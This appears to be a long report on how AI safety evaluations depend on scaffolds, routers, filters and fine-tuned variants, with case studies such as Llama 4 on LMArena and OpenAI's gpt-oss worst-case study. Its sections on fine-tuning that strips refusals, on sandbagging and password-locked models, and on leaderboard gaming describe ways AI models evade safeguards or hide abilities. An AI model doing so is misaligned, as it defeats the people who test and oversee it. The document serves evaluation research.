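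| Configuration | What the software does | Safe answers | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Sends the question to the model once | 75.9% | – |
| ReAct | Lets the model reason and use simple tools, such as a calculator, for up to five rounds | 75.1% | −0.8 |
| Multi-agent | Has the same model review its draft as a critic, then revise it once if needed | 75.0% | −0.8 |
| Map-reduce | Has the model split the question, answer the parts in separate calls and combine the answers | 68.6% | −7.3 |

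Gringras fixed the main analysis in advance, including a 2-point margin for counting a scaffold as equivalent to direct use. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained. ReAct and multi-agent review fell within the margin. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

Much of the damage came from the way map-reduce splits a question. Suppose a BBQ-style passage describes an older and a younger job applicant, and the question is which one struggled with the software. The passage doesn't contain the answer, so the right choice is "not enough information". Map-reduce might use one worker call to list the passage's details about each applicant, and another to judge which applicant is more likely to struggle. The second call's prompt leaves out the "not enough information" option, so the model may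 guess. The final call includes the original question and all its options, but it works from that guess.

Gringras traced 150 questions through the software. Answer options appeared in 75 of the original questions but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to the workers. When Gringras restored the options in a sample of 200 questions, Opus 4.6 recovered 91% of its loss, DeepSeek 66%, Mistral 63% and GPT-5.2 40%. Llama 4 recovered none, so the missing options can't fully explain the losses.

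Hiding the answer options doesn't always lower scores. In a separate experiment, Gringras asked questions from three of the safety benchmarks in open-ended form, and scores rose by about 5 to 20 points, although a different scoring method may account for some of the rise. Map-reduce probably lowers scores because the workers answer without the options and the final call then has to fit their answers to one of them. In a small test of 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, Gringras's map-reduce scaffold lost 28 points. A version built with LangChain, a common toolkit, lost only 4, and its workers also saw the original question. A reader therefore learns little from a scaffold's name unless the tester also says what each call receives.

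The averages hide large differences between models.

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Change with map-reduce | Non-sycophantic answers, direct | With map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −15.5 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | −15.1 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −6.9 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −6.1 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
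| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | +0.8 | Excluded | Excluded | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +0.9 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

On the sycophancy questions, Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points with map-reduce, while Llama 4 gained 18.8. A tester with only the direct scores would put Opus 38 points ahead of Llama, but with map-reduce the gap is about 2 points. The average change across the five models was only +0.4 points.

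The difference may come partly from what the models copied into their sub-questions. Opus included the user's politics, values or stated opinion in about half of cases, and Llama in about a quarter. When Opus did so, only 19% of its answers were non-sycophantic, compared with 46% when it didn't. Gringras looked for this correlation afterwards, and it doesn't establish the cause.

Gringras also varied the instructions without changing the number of calls, which is the closest the study comes to testing system prompts. Mild review instructions moved BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points. Instructions to search aggressively for bias lowered it for every model, by between 2.3 points (Opus) and 22 points (Mistral), and the models more often answered "unknown" when the passage contained the answer. Aggressive instructions to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores for every model, by almost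 19 points for Llama 4. A tester who paraphrases a vendor's system prompt may therefore change the result.

According to Gringras, the choice of scaffold explains only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%. Scaffolds can still matter despite their small share. Some benchmarks are much harder than others, which raises the benchmark's share, and scaffold effects in opposite directions partly cancel out.

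Gringras used simple default scaffolds and didn't test commercial filters or routers, which limits what the study shows about products. Another limitation is that Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, helped build the test software, although map-reduce still lowered the average by 5.6 points when Opus's results were excluded.

More importantly, Gringras did not measure dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone attack a network or make a biological weapon. ReAct's small effect on questions about bias and truthfulness is no reason to expect a small effect on those capabilities, because a scaffold can greatly improve performance on long tasks.

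### Grades for bare models and AI systems

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, evaluates chatbots' responses to prompts about twelve kinds of hazard. The published results list bare models and AI systems separately, so that a model without filters isn't compared directly with a product that has them.

The grades compare a system's rate of harmful ("violating") responses with that of a reference system. A rate more than three times the reference is "Poor", more than 1.5 times is "Fair", from half to 1.5 times is "Good", and less than half is "Very Good". A system must give harmful responses less than 0.1% of the time to earn "Excellent".

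Testing the same model with and without its safeguards would show how much they contribute. Suppose the reference system gives harmful responses to 2% of prompts, a bare model to 5%, and the same model behind a filter to 0.8%. The bare model has 2.5 times the reference rate and gets "Fair", while the filtered system has 0.4 times the rate and gets "Very Good". Both grades would be correct, but a company planning to run the model without the filter should rely on "Fair".

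The MLCommons safety benchmark tests only a single prompt and response, so its results don't reflect filters that look for suspicious patterns over a long conversation or safeguards that weaken during one. MLCommons describes the benchmark as a test of both "chat systems" and a "chat model", so the separate lists are helpful.

### Chatbots' answers about the 2026 elections

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) put voters' questions to seven chatbots. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. Errors in 5.9% of answers could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Claude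 told a voter in Michigan that the registration deadlines were later than they were.

Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of the research through an API, where some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had found Claude's API and web answers comparable in a separate internal study.

The missing parts could matter. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) lists two of Claude's safeguards for election questions. One is a banner that links to TurboVote, a voting service from the nonprofit Democracy Works, and the other triggers a web search for current information. Without a search, the model relies on its training data, which may contain an old deadline. The banner puts a reliable source next to the answer but doesn't correct the answer if it's wrong.

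IFPG's comparison is the right kind of evidence because it tests whether the omitted parts changed the result. It proves less if IFPG scored only the text of the answers, since that would have missed the effect of the banner.

The date of a comparison matters too. Financial Express' *Claude will answer 'Where do I vote?' and deliver election results* (2026) reports that on 14 October Anthropic announced that Claude would also begin answering questions about polling places and identification later that month, using official information that Democracy Works had collected. A comparison from early October would not cover the product that voters were using by election day.

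The ranking of the chatbots is less certain than the finding that Claude made many errors. If IFPG tested some chatbots with all their usual safeguards and others without, part of the gap between Claude and ChatGPT could come from the interface. Anthropic runs both of Claude's interfaces, so it could have run the same questions in its app and published the results. The claim that safeguards "may" have been inactive is a reason to check the finding but not to dismiss it.

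Companies had made the same objection two years earlier. In January 2024, election officials and AI experts tested five models through their APIs and rated more than half of the answers inaccurate, according to AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024). In Inc.'s *AI Chatbots Like GPT-4 Share Harmful Misinformation, Study Says*, a Meta spokesperson called the findings "meaningless" because the public would not use Llama 2, a model for developers, to ask about elections. Google pointed out that the testers hadn't used the consumer Gemini app.

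The organisers conceded in the Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn't have all the answers* (2024) that an API doesn't always give the same answers as a chatbot's website. But they noted that the public could reach Llama 2 through other companies' chatbots, such as Perplexity Labs and Poe. This is a good answer to Meta, because Meta's own safeguards did not protect people who used those chatbots, but not to Google, whose app might have performed better than its API.

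### Claude Fable 5 and its router

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, where someone collects a model's answers to train a competitor. When the classifiers flagged a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it. Selected partners could use Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted.

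"Claude Fable 5" was therefore the name of a product with two models and a router. If r is the share of questions that go to Opus, the product's accuracy is:

product accuracy = (1 − r) × Fable's accuracy on the questions it keeps + r × Opus's accuracy on the questions it receives

How a tester accessed the product also mattered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that Anthropic's own apps passed flagged requests to Opus automatically, while the API returned a refusal unless the tester had turned on the fallback to Opus.

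The testing company Vals AI published scores under both rules. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the product scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus's answers counted, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when every fallback counted as a failure.

If both scores come from the same run, Opus correctly answered 37.62% of all questions (the difference between the scores), which is about 40% of the product's correct answers. Fable answered at most 62.38% of the questions and got 55.56% of the total right, so its accuracy on those it answered was at least 89%. The lower score greatly understates Fable's ability in science, but we can't tell from either score how it would have done on the questions it never received.

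On Vals AI's overall index, the choice of rule changed the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The effect of routing depends on the questions, which also explains why its reported frequency varies. Anthropic said the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions, while the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fallback in about 8% of tasks on its Intelligence Index, mostly in science. A chemist's questions would have gone to Opus much more often than the average customer's.

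On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the product sometimes switched models partway through, and Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer. A tester who didn't search the logs could credit Fable with work that Opus had done.

Routing also complicates the safety results. Anthropic reports that the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks. In that test, the company blocked flagged requests instead of sending them to Opus, and it did not try to evade the safeguards. The result is good evidence that the classifiers caught straightforward requests, but a customer using the app would have received an answer from Opus. A tester has to include those answers to measure how much the whole product helps an attacker.

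Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception and inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly because the underlying model was the same. This is a reasonable inference about the weights. Opus 4.8 had shown a similar level of misaligned behaviour, so the router probably made little difference to the average.

The safeguards then changed under the same product name. Anthropic suspended both models on 12 June after the US government imposed export controls, and restored access on 1 July, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). SecurityBrief reported that Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, which Anthropic expected to flag more harmless coding and debugging requests. A programmer in July could therefore get worse results than a June test suggested, even if the weights were identical. By September a third model was involved, because the successor, Fable 5.1,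 could fall back to either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

### Whether safety is a property of the model

In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that most questions about AI safety make no sense for a model by itself. The essay, published on AI Snake Oil, is mainly about misuse. In one example, phishing, a criminal sends an email that leads the reader to a harmful website. The email can look like any other request to click a link, and the model that writes it isn't shown the website. To prevent this misuse completely, the model would have to refuse to write emails.

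A model often lacks the information needed to distinguish good uses from bad ones, and an attacker can choose what to reveal. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse should be outside the model, such as email scanners that detect harmful links. Safety engineers in other fields already work in a similar way. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that these engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather.

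Narayanan and Kapoor allow for exceptions. They think a model should refuse to make sexual images of children, because such images are harmful however they are used. They also think it makes sense to study models when the concern is that people will trust wrong answers, and they cite the 2024 election test as an example. The companies' objections to that test suggest that the product can matter even here, since a web search or an official source might prevent the error.

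Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. That argument is about where to put safeguards, but a related one applies to testing. Filters can fail, companies can switch them off for trusted customers, and someone who steals the weights can run the model without them. Singapore AISI advises evaluators of complete systems to ask what risks would emerge if the guardrails failed, which they can't learn from a test in which the guardrails always work.

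The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor still want models tested as an early warning of what attackers could do, which requires testing the model without its filters. They would prefer outside testers, because a developer has little incentive to discover a danger it can't fix.

Fable 5 supports part of each position. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the only way to ensure a model never helps bioterrorists is to have it refuse all help with bioengineering. Two years later, Anthropic did something similar with a filter outside the weights, which sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic knew that many of them were harmless. But it justified such a broad filter partly by citing a test in which Mythos 5 outperformed specialised systems at predicting how genetic changes affect a virus's shell. A test of Fable 5 with its biology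 filter on would probably have missed that ability, because Opus would have answered the questions.

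## Leaving out fine-tuned variants

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, whereas a tester can remove a product's filter and later restore it without changing the model. The fine-tuned version often keeps the original model's name. In April 2025, one version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on a popular leaderboard, while the downloadable version ranked 32nd.

There are too many fine-tuned variants to test them all. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) reports about 2,700 tagged derivatives of just four small models on Hugging Face. Developers and customers therefore tend to assume that a variant behaves much like its parent, the model it came from. How safe that assumption is depends on who made the variant and why.

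### Five kinds of variant

An earlier snapshot is a copy of the weights saved before training finished. Evaluators who work before release may have to test one because the final version doesn't exist yet. A benchmark version is one the developer tuned to do well on a particular test or leaderboard, and the public may never encounter it anywhere else. A helpful-only version, which seldom refuses requests, is normally available only to the developer and a few invited evaluators.

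Customers can also make their own versions through a vendor's fine-tuning service. The customer uploads examples, and the vendor trains and runs the new weights on its own computers. The vendor can't test such a version in advance, but it has everything needed to check it afterwards. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that receives the parent model, the tuned model and the training data, and rates the risk from 0 to 10. The agent has to find out whether the tuned model refuses harmful requests and, if it doesn't, whether its answers are specific enough to cause harm. An outside evaluator would rarely have access to all three inputs.

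If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and retrain them. The developer has no control over the retrained versions and may never learn that they exist.

| Variant | Who can test it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier snapshot | The developer and evaluators with early access | Before release |
| Benchmark version | The developer and the benchmark's owner | Usually around release |
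| Helpful-only version | The developer and invited evaluators | Before or after release |
| Customer's version | The customer and the vendor | After the customer has trained it |
| Third party's version | Its maker, and everyone else if the maker publishes it | After the original release |

Before release, a developer can only make its own imitations of the last two kinds. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* counts opening a fine-tuning service as a significant change to a system, even though the original weights stay the same.

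### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

LMArena, now called Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A user sends a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site combines these votes into a rating for each model.

When Meta launched Llama 4, it advertised a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. The label on LMArena also contained the word "Experimental", and the site's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions. But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Meta did not tell readers the rated model was different from the one they could download.

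LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. It fell from second to fifth place when LMArena adjusted for length and formatting. LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. The gap in rank between the two versions probably exaggerates the difference in quality, since many models on the list had nearly the same rating.

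In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena called the experimental version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and promised new rules. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed uneven quality on services that were still setting the model up. Setup problems could explain some poor results in the first days, but not why Meta advertised a rating for a different version.

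Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was blunter when he left the company. He told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. If one version writes the most popular answers and another solves the most mathematics problems, a table that combines their best scores shows a set of scores that no single model achieved.

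Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the Llama 4 release. Private testing can raise a published score even if no variant is better than the others. With N equally good variants, each with an independent, normally distributed measurement error of standard deviation σ, the best of them will on average score above its true level. For 27 variants the excess is about:

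E[best score] − true score ≈ 2σ

If σ were 8 rating points, the developer would gain about 16 points by luck alone. Real variants differ in quality, so some of the gain from choosing among them is genuine, but a reader can't tell how much.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it published results only for public models. This answers the charge of favouritism better than it answers the statistical objection that, even with equal access, the best of 27 noisy scores is too high.

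The current rules address much of this. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, developers that want a listed score before public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ. A score from anonymous testing stays "preliminary" until the public version has collected enough fresh votes. Fresh votes are a good way to correct lucky scores, because the old measurement errors don't carry over.

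Developers may still test several variants anonymously and release the one that voters like best. The April rules also let them choose a system prompt for a public model, so a customer could use the same weights in a different configuration from the one tested. A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the written confirmation and no longer mentions the choice of system prompt.

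### The o3 preview and the released o3

In December 2024, OpenAI let ARC Prize test a preview of its o3 model on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier benchmark of visual puzzles from the makers of the ARC-AGI-3 games. The preview's scores were far higher than earlier models' scores. OpenAI released o3 four months later, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports much lower scores for the released model on the same semi-private puzzles.

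| Version | Computing budget | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, December 2024 | Low | 75.7% |
| o3 preview, December 2024 | High, 172 times as much | 87.5% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Low reasoning | 41% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Medium reasoning | 53% |

At medium reasoning, the released o3 answered only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Even if o3 had solved all seven, it would have scored 60%, well below the preview's lower result. At high reasoning, it answered only 37 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left this result off the leaderboard because o3 had answered too few puzzles. The puzzles it did answer also tended to be easier. Counting the missing answers as wrong would lower the score from 82% to about 30%.

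OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. It was tuned for chat and product use, accepted images as input, and ran with less computing power. OpenAI also said that it had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in the preview's training but had not trained the released model directly on the benchmark. The preview was therefore, to some extent, prepared for the test. Since the weights and the computing power both changed, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed to the fall.

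The disclosure was better than Meta's. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* stated from the start that the preview had trained on the benchmark's public training set, and ARC Prize added a notice on the day o3 was released that it was not the same model as the preview. But anyone who had read only the December headlines would have expected about twice the score that the released o3 achieved at low reasoning.

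ARC Prize's policy is now to test public models and publish the settings for each one, although it doesn't present this as a response to o3. It still tests some unreleased models, with results due no later than 30 days after public release. The policy lacks a written confirmation, like Arena's, that the tested and released models are identical, and adding one would be useful. The o3 scores are no longer current, as Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* lists a best score of 99% on ARC-AGI-1.

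### Why a little training can weaken refusals

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise the harm and then decline. Fine-tuning can disrupt the second step and leave the first intact. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found this pattern in models that take spoken input, which still detected harmful requests internally after fine-tuning but refused fewer of them. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) likewise attributes the loss of refusals to a disrupted mechanism near the model's output. If fine-tuned models can still recognise harm, that would also explain why researchers can often restore refusals with little effort.

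The training data doesn't have to be harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the example answers more probable, by minimising:

L = −E[log π(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and E is the average over the training examples. If every example is a harmless question with a helpful answer, nothing in L rewards the model for refusing, so the model can become less likely to refuse as a side effect.

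The best-known early demonstration that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards is a 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* Later researchers have reproduced the result many times. In *SafeTune* (2026), researchers trained a small Llama model on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its refusals of harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, but its score on medical exam questions fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a clinic that checked only the medical score would have missed the problem. *SafeGene* (2026) reports a smaller average effect across five model families, with the share of successful attacks rising from 32.2% to 39.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.

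Fine-tuned versions of a model can score lower on safety than the original, and larger models do not necessarily lose less. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compared Qwen3 models with medical versions of the same models. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the model with 8 billion weights and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the 32-billion model.

Other results are more mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one family of medical models, UltraMedical, was consistently safer than its parents, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets and asked each version 1,840 unsafe questions. Safety generally fell after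 the first one or two passes through the training data and then recovered. By the end, only the smallest model gave more harmful answers on average than before fine-tuning. Someone who tested an early snapshot could therefore misjudge the finished version's safety.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that some of the harm measured after fine-tuning was not real. After training on multiple-choice science questions, models sometimes answered a dangerous question with a single letter. The automated judge marked many of these useless answers as unsafe, even though the models had lost the ability to answer at all. Seemingly trivial changes to the training setup could also noticeably shift a safety score. One fine-tuning run and one judge are therefore weak evidence about fine-tuning in general.

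### An audit of public versions

Most of these researchers fine-tuned models themselves, but Han and Takahashi downloaded versions that other people had published and compared them with the parent models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. They scored each on four qualities: resisting harmful requests, resisting requests for help with cyberattacks, answering harmless requests, and general knowledge and reasoning. The table shows six of the versions, and negative numbers mean a version did worse than its parent.

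| Version | Harmful requests | Cyberattack requests | Answering harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO (Llama) | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Abliterated (Llama) | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct (Llama) | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent (Llama) | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| Sushi-Coder (Qwen) | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC (Qwen) | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 | −0.6 |

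The labels on fine-tuned variants are a poor guide to how they handle requests. "Abliterated" refers to a technique for removing refusals, but the version with that label scored only two points lower on harmful requests, while a coding model scored more than 13 points lower. Qwen3-1.7B-FC resisted many more harmful requests than its parent, but it also refused far more harmless ones.

The Llama versions scored an average of 4.9 points lower than their parent on harmful requests. However, that average includes the Llama model from before instruction training, which is the parent's ancestor rather than a fine-tune of it. Without that model, the average fall is 3.1 points, most of which comes from Aegis-SFT-DPO. The Qwen versions were slightly safer than their parent on average. The sample was small, and Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented models, so these averages may not hold for public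 fine-tunes in general.

For now, testers have to run the safety test on the fine-tuned variant itself, because measuring how far it has moved from its parent is not a reliable substitute. Han and Takahashi tried a more refined measure than the change in the weights. Inside each model, they located the direction in its activations (the numbers it computes while reading a prompt) that best separates harmful from harmless requests. They then calculated the cosine of the angle between the parent's direction and the variant's, where 1 means the directions are identical. The Llama versions ranged from 0.18 to 1.00, but the cosine was only weakly related to the overall loss in the scores. Sushi-Coder did badly although its direction had hardly moved.

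### Capabilities that prompting misses

Fine-tuning can also reveal a model's abilities. A model may be able to solve a problem but give a weaker answer because of its training. A tester who only rewrites prompts might mistake this for a lack of ability.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied this under controlled conditions in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to show a skill only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Because they knew the password, they knew exactly how much skill a tester should find. Training on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the skill fully. Training on one locked skill could also unlock others, even some with different passwords. This suggests that the training mostly made existing skills available without the password and taught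 the models little that was new.

Later work shows that fine-tuning is not always the strongest method. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) found that a method that changes a model's internal activations did as well as fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared several methods on Mistral models with hidden skills. Some of these models were password-locked, and others were "circuit-broken", meaning that training had disrupted their internal processing of a topic.

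| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Writing the start of the answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |

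Examples in the prompt recovered far more of the skill than fine-tuning did on the password-locked models, but less than half as much on the circuit-broken base model. The fine-tuning results also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of up to 17 points, so a single poor run could leave most of the skill undetected. Elicitation should therefore include several methods.

These models hide skills because researchers trained them to, and a model that learned to hide something by itself might behave differently. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable without good demonstrations, which may be unavailable if, for example, the model is more capable than the people writing them. This limitation matters more as models surpass human experts.

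### OpenAI's worst-case study

When a developer publishes a model's weights, tests of the released version are of little use against someone who will retrain it, and the developer can't recall the weights if the tests turn out to be wrong. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at OpenAI tried to address this problem before the company released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. They made and tested the kind of versions that a malicious expert might make.

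OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. One fine-tuned version no longer refused harmful requests. Others had also received extra training in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how dangerous these versions were and how much they added to what attackers already had. They compared them with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. They used a helpful-only o3 for biology, so that refusals would not lower its scores, and the ordinary o3 for cybersecurity, because it refused only 0.7% of the time there.

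The biology results show that testing only the released version can be misleading. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the human expert baseline. The retrained version was still generally worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and it beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by one point. In separate tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

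Retraining made little difference in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and its failures came mostly from general weaknesses such as poor time management. None of the models could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges. Making that many attempts might be feasible for someone searching published code for flaws, but it would probably expose an attacker on a live network.

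According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained versions did not reach High capability in either field. The study contributed to the decision to release the models.

The estimate could still be too low, because the training data was fairly small and the scaffolds were simple. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that better scaffolds might have raised the scores. They also did not retrain the rival open-weight models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, though an error in that direction is safer, at least when deciding whether to release the model. The tests used a near-final snapshot instead of the release version, so the numbers are not exactly comparable with those in the model card.

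Such a result also goes out of date because attackers keep gaining better scaffolds and tools, even though the weights never change. Wallace and colleagues raise a related concern about comparing each release with the models already available. Each new model could be only slightly more dangerous than the last, until the newest is dangerous in absolute terms.

### When a variant can inherit its parent's results

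Testing every variant in this way is impossible, so some must inherit their parent's results. The argument for this has three premises: the variant has the same capabilities as its parent, it has the same safeguards, and people use it for the same things. If all three hold, a new test would mostly repeat the old one.

| Variant | Same capabilities? | Same safeguards? | Same use? |
|---|---|---|---|
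| Earlier snapshot | Often close, but not for o3 | Uncertain if safety training continued | Usually |
| Benchmark version | Probably higher on the benchmark | Uncertain | No, it serves a test |
| Helpful-only version | Nearly | No, by design | No, it serves researchers |
| Customer's version | Possibly higher in the customer's field | Filters may remain, but refusals may weaken | Often narrower, sometimes riskier |
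| Third party's version | Can rise or fall | Refusals may be gone, and the vendor's filters certainly are | Unknown |

Different results depend on different premises, so one result can carry over to a variant while another does not. This is why a helpful-only version is useful. Wallace and colleagues found that they could remove almost all refusals without reducing general ability, so the helpful-only version's capability score is a reasonable estimate for the released model, though its refusal rate is not.

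Evidence that a parent model is dangerous applies to its variants more reliably than evidence that it is safe. If the parent can write working attack software, a lightly tuned version probably can too, although heavy tuning may damage the skill. In Han and Takahashi's audit, all twelve variants had lower general scores than their reference models. But the parent's refusal to write attack software is only weak evidence that a variant will refuse, because fine-tuning on 8,000 ordinary medical conversations can undo much of a model's refusal training. That much training is far below the EU's compute threshold for modifiers.

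The mistake of applying the parent model's test results to a fine-tuned version is most likely to go unnoticed when a customer did the fine-tuning. The bank or clinic didn't intend to weaken anything, its own accuracy test looks fine, and the vendor's name is still on the product. The vendor's filters may catch some of the harmful answers, but they were designed for the parent and now have to handle requests that the parent used to refuse by itself.

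Checking for a large loss of refusals is cheap. If a tester puts n harmful requests to each version and the refusal rates are p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is about:

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With 50 requests to each version, the difference between the clinical assistant's rates of 87.0% and 57.5% has a standard error of 8.5 points. The fall of 29.5 points is more than three times as large, so even this small test would very probably have detected it. A fall from 85% to 80% is much harder to detect, because each version needs about 460 requests for the difference to reach twice the standard error. The EU Code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models at least requires a comparison of this general kind, whereas a customer who relies on the parent model's results often makes no comparison.

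## Choosing the boundary and drawing conclusions from a partial test

A bank that fine-tunes a coding assistant and connects it to its own database has a configuration that nobody else has tested. Someone still has to decide whether the vendor's results apply to it. That depends on what the vendor's testers included in the system under test and how well their results hold beyond it.

### Four ways to draw the boundary

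A tester could include in the system under test whatever the vendor ships, whatever sits behind one interface (such as an API), whatever materially affects the result, or whatever the claim being tested is about. All four criteria include the weights, but they differ on which other parts of the product to include.

Suppose the assistant's model keeps private reasoning on the vendor's server between requests. The bank has written a tool that looks up customer records, and the vendor has announced a memory feature for next month.

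| Criterion | Hidden reasoning on the vendor's server | Bank's own database tool | Announced memory feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the vendor ships | Inside | Outside | Outside until release |
| What sits behind one interface | Inside, if this interface retains it | Outside, because the bank's computers run it | Outside until the vendor switches it on |
| What materially affects the result | Inside, if losing it changes the result | Inside, if adding it changes the result | Unknown until somebody can run it |
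| What the claim is about | Depends on the claim | Inside for a claim about the bank's use | Inside for a claim about next year's product |

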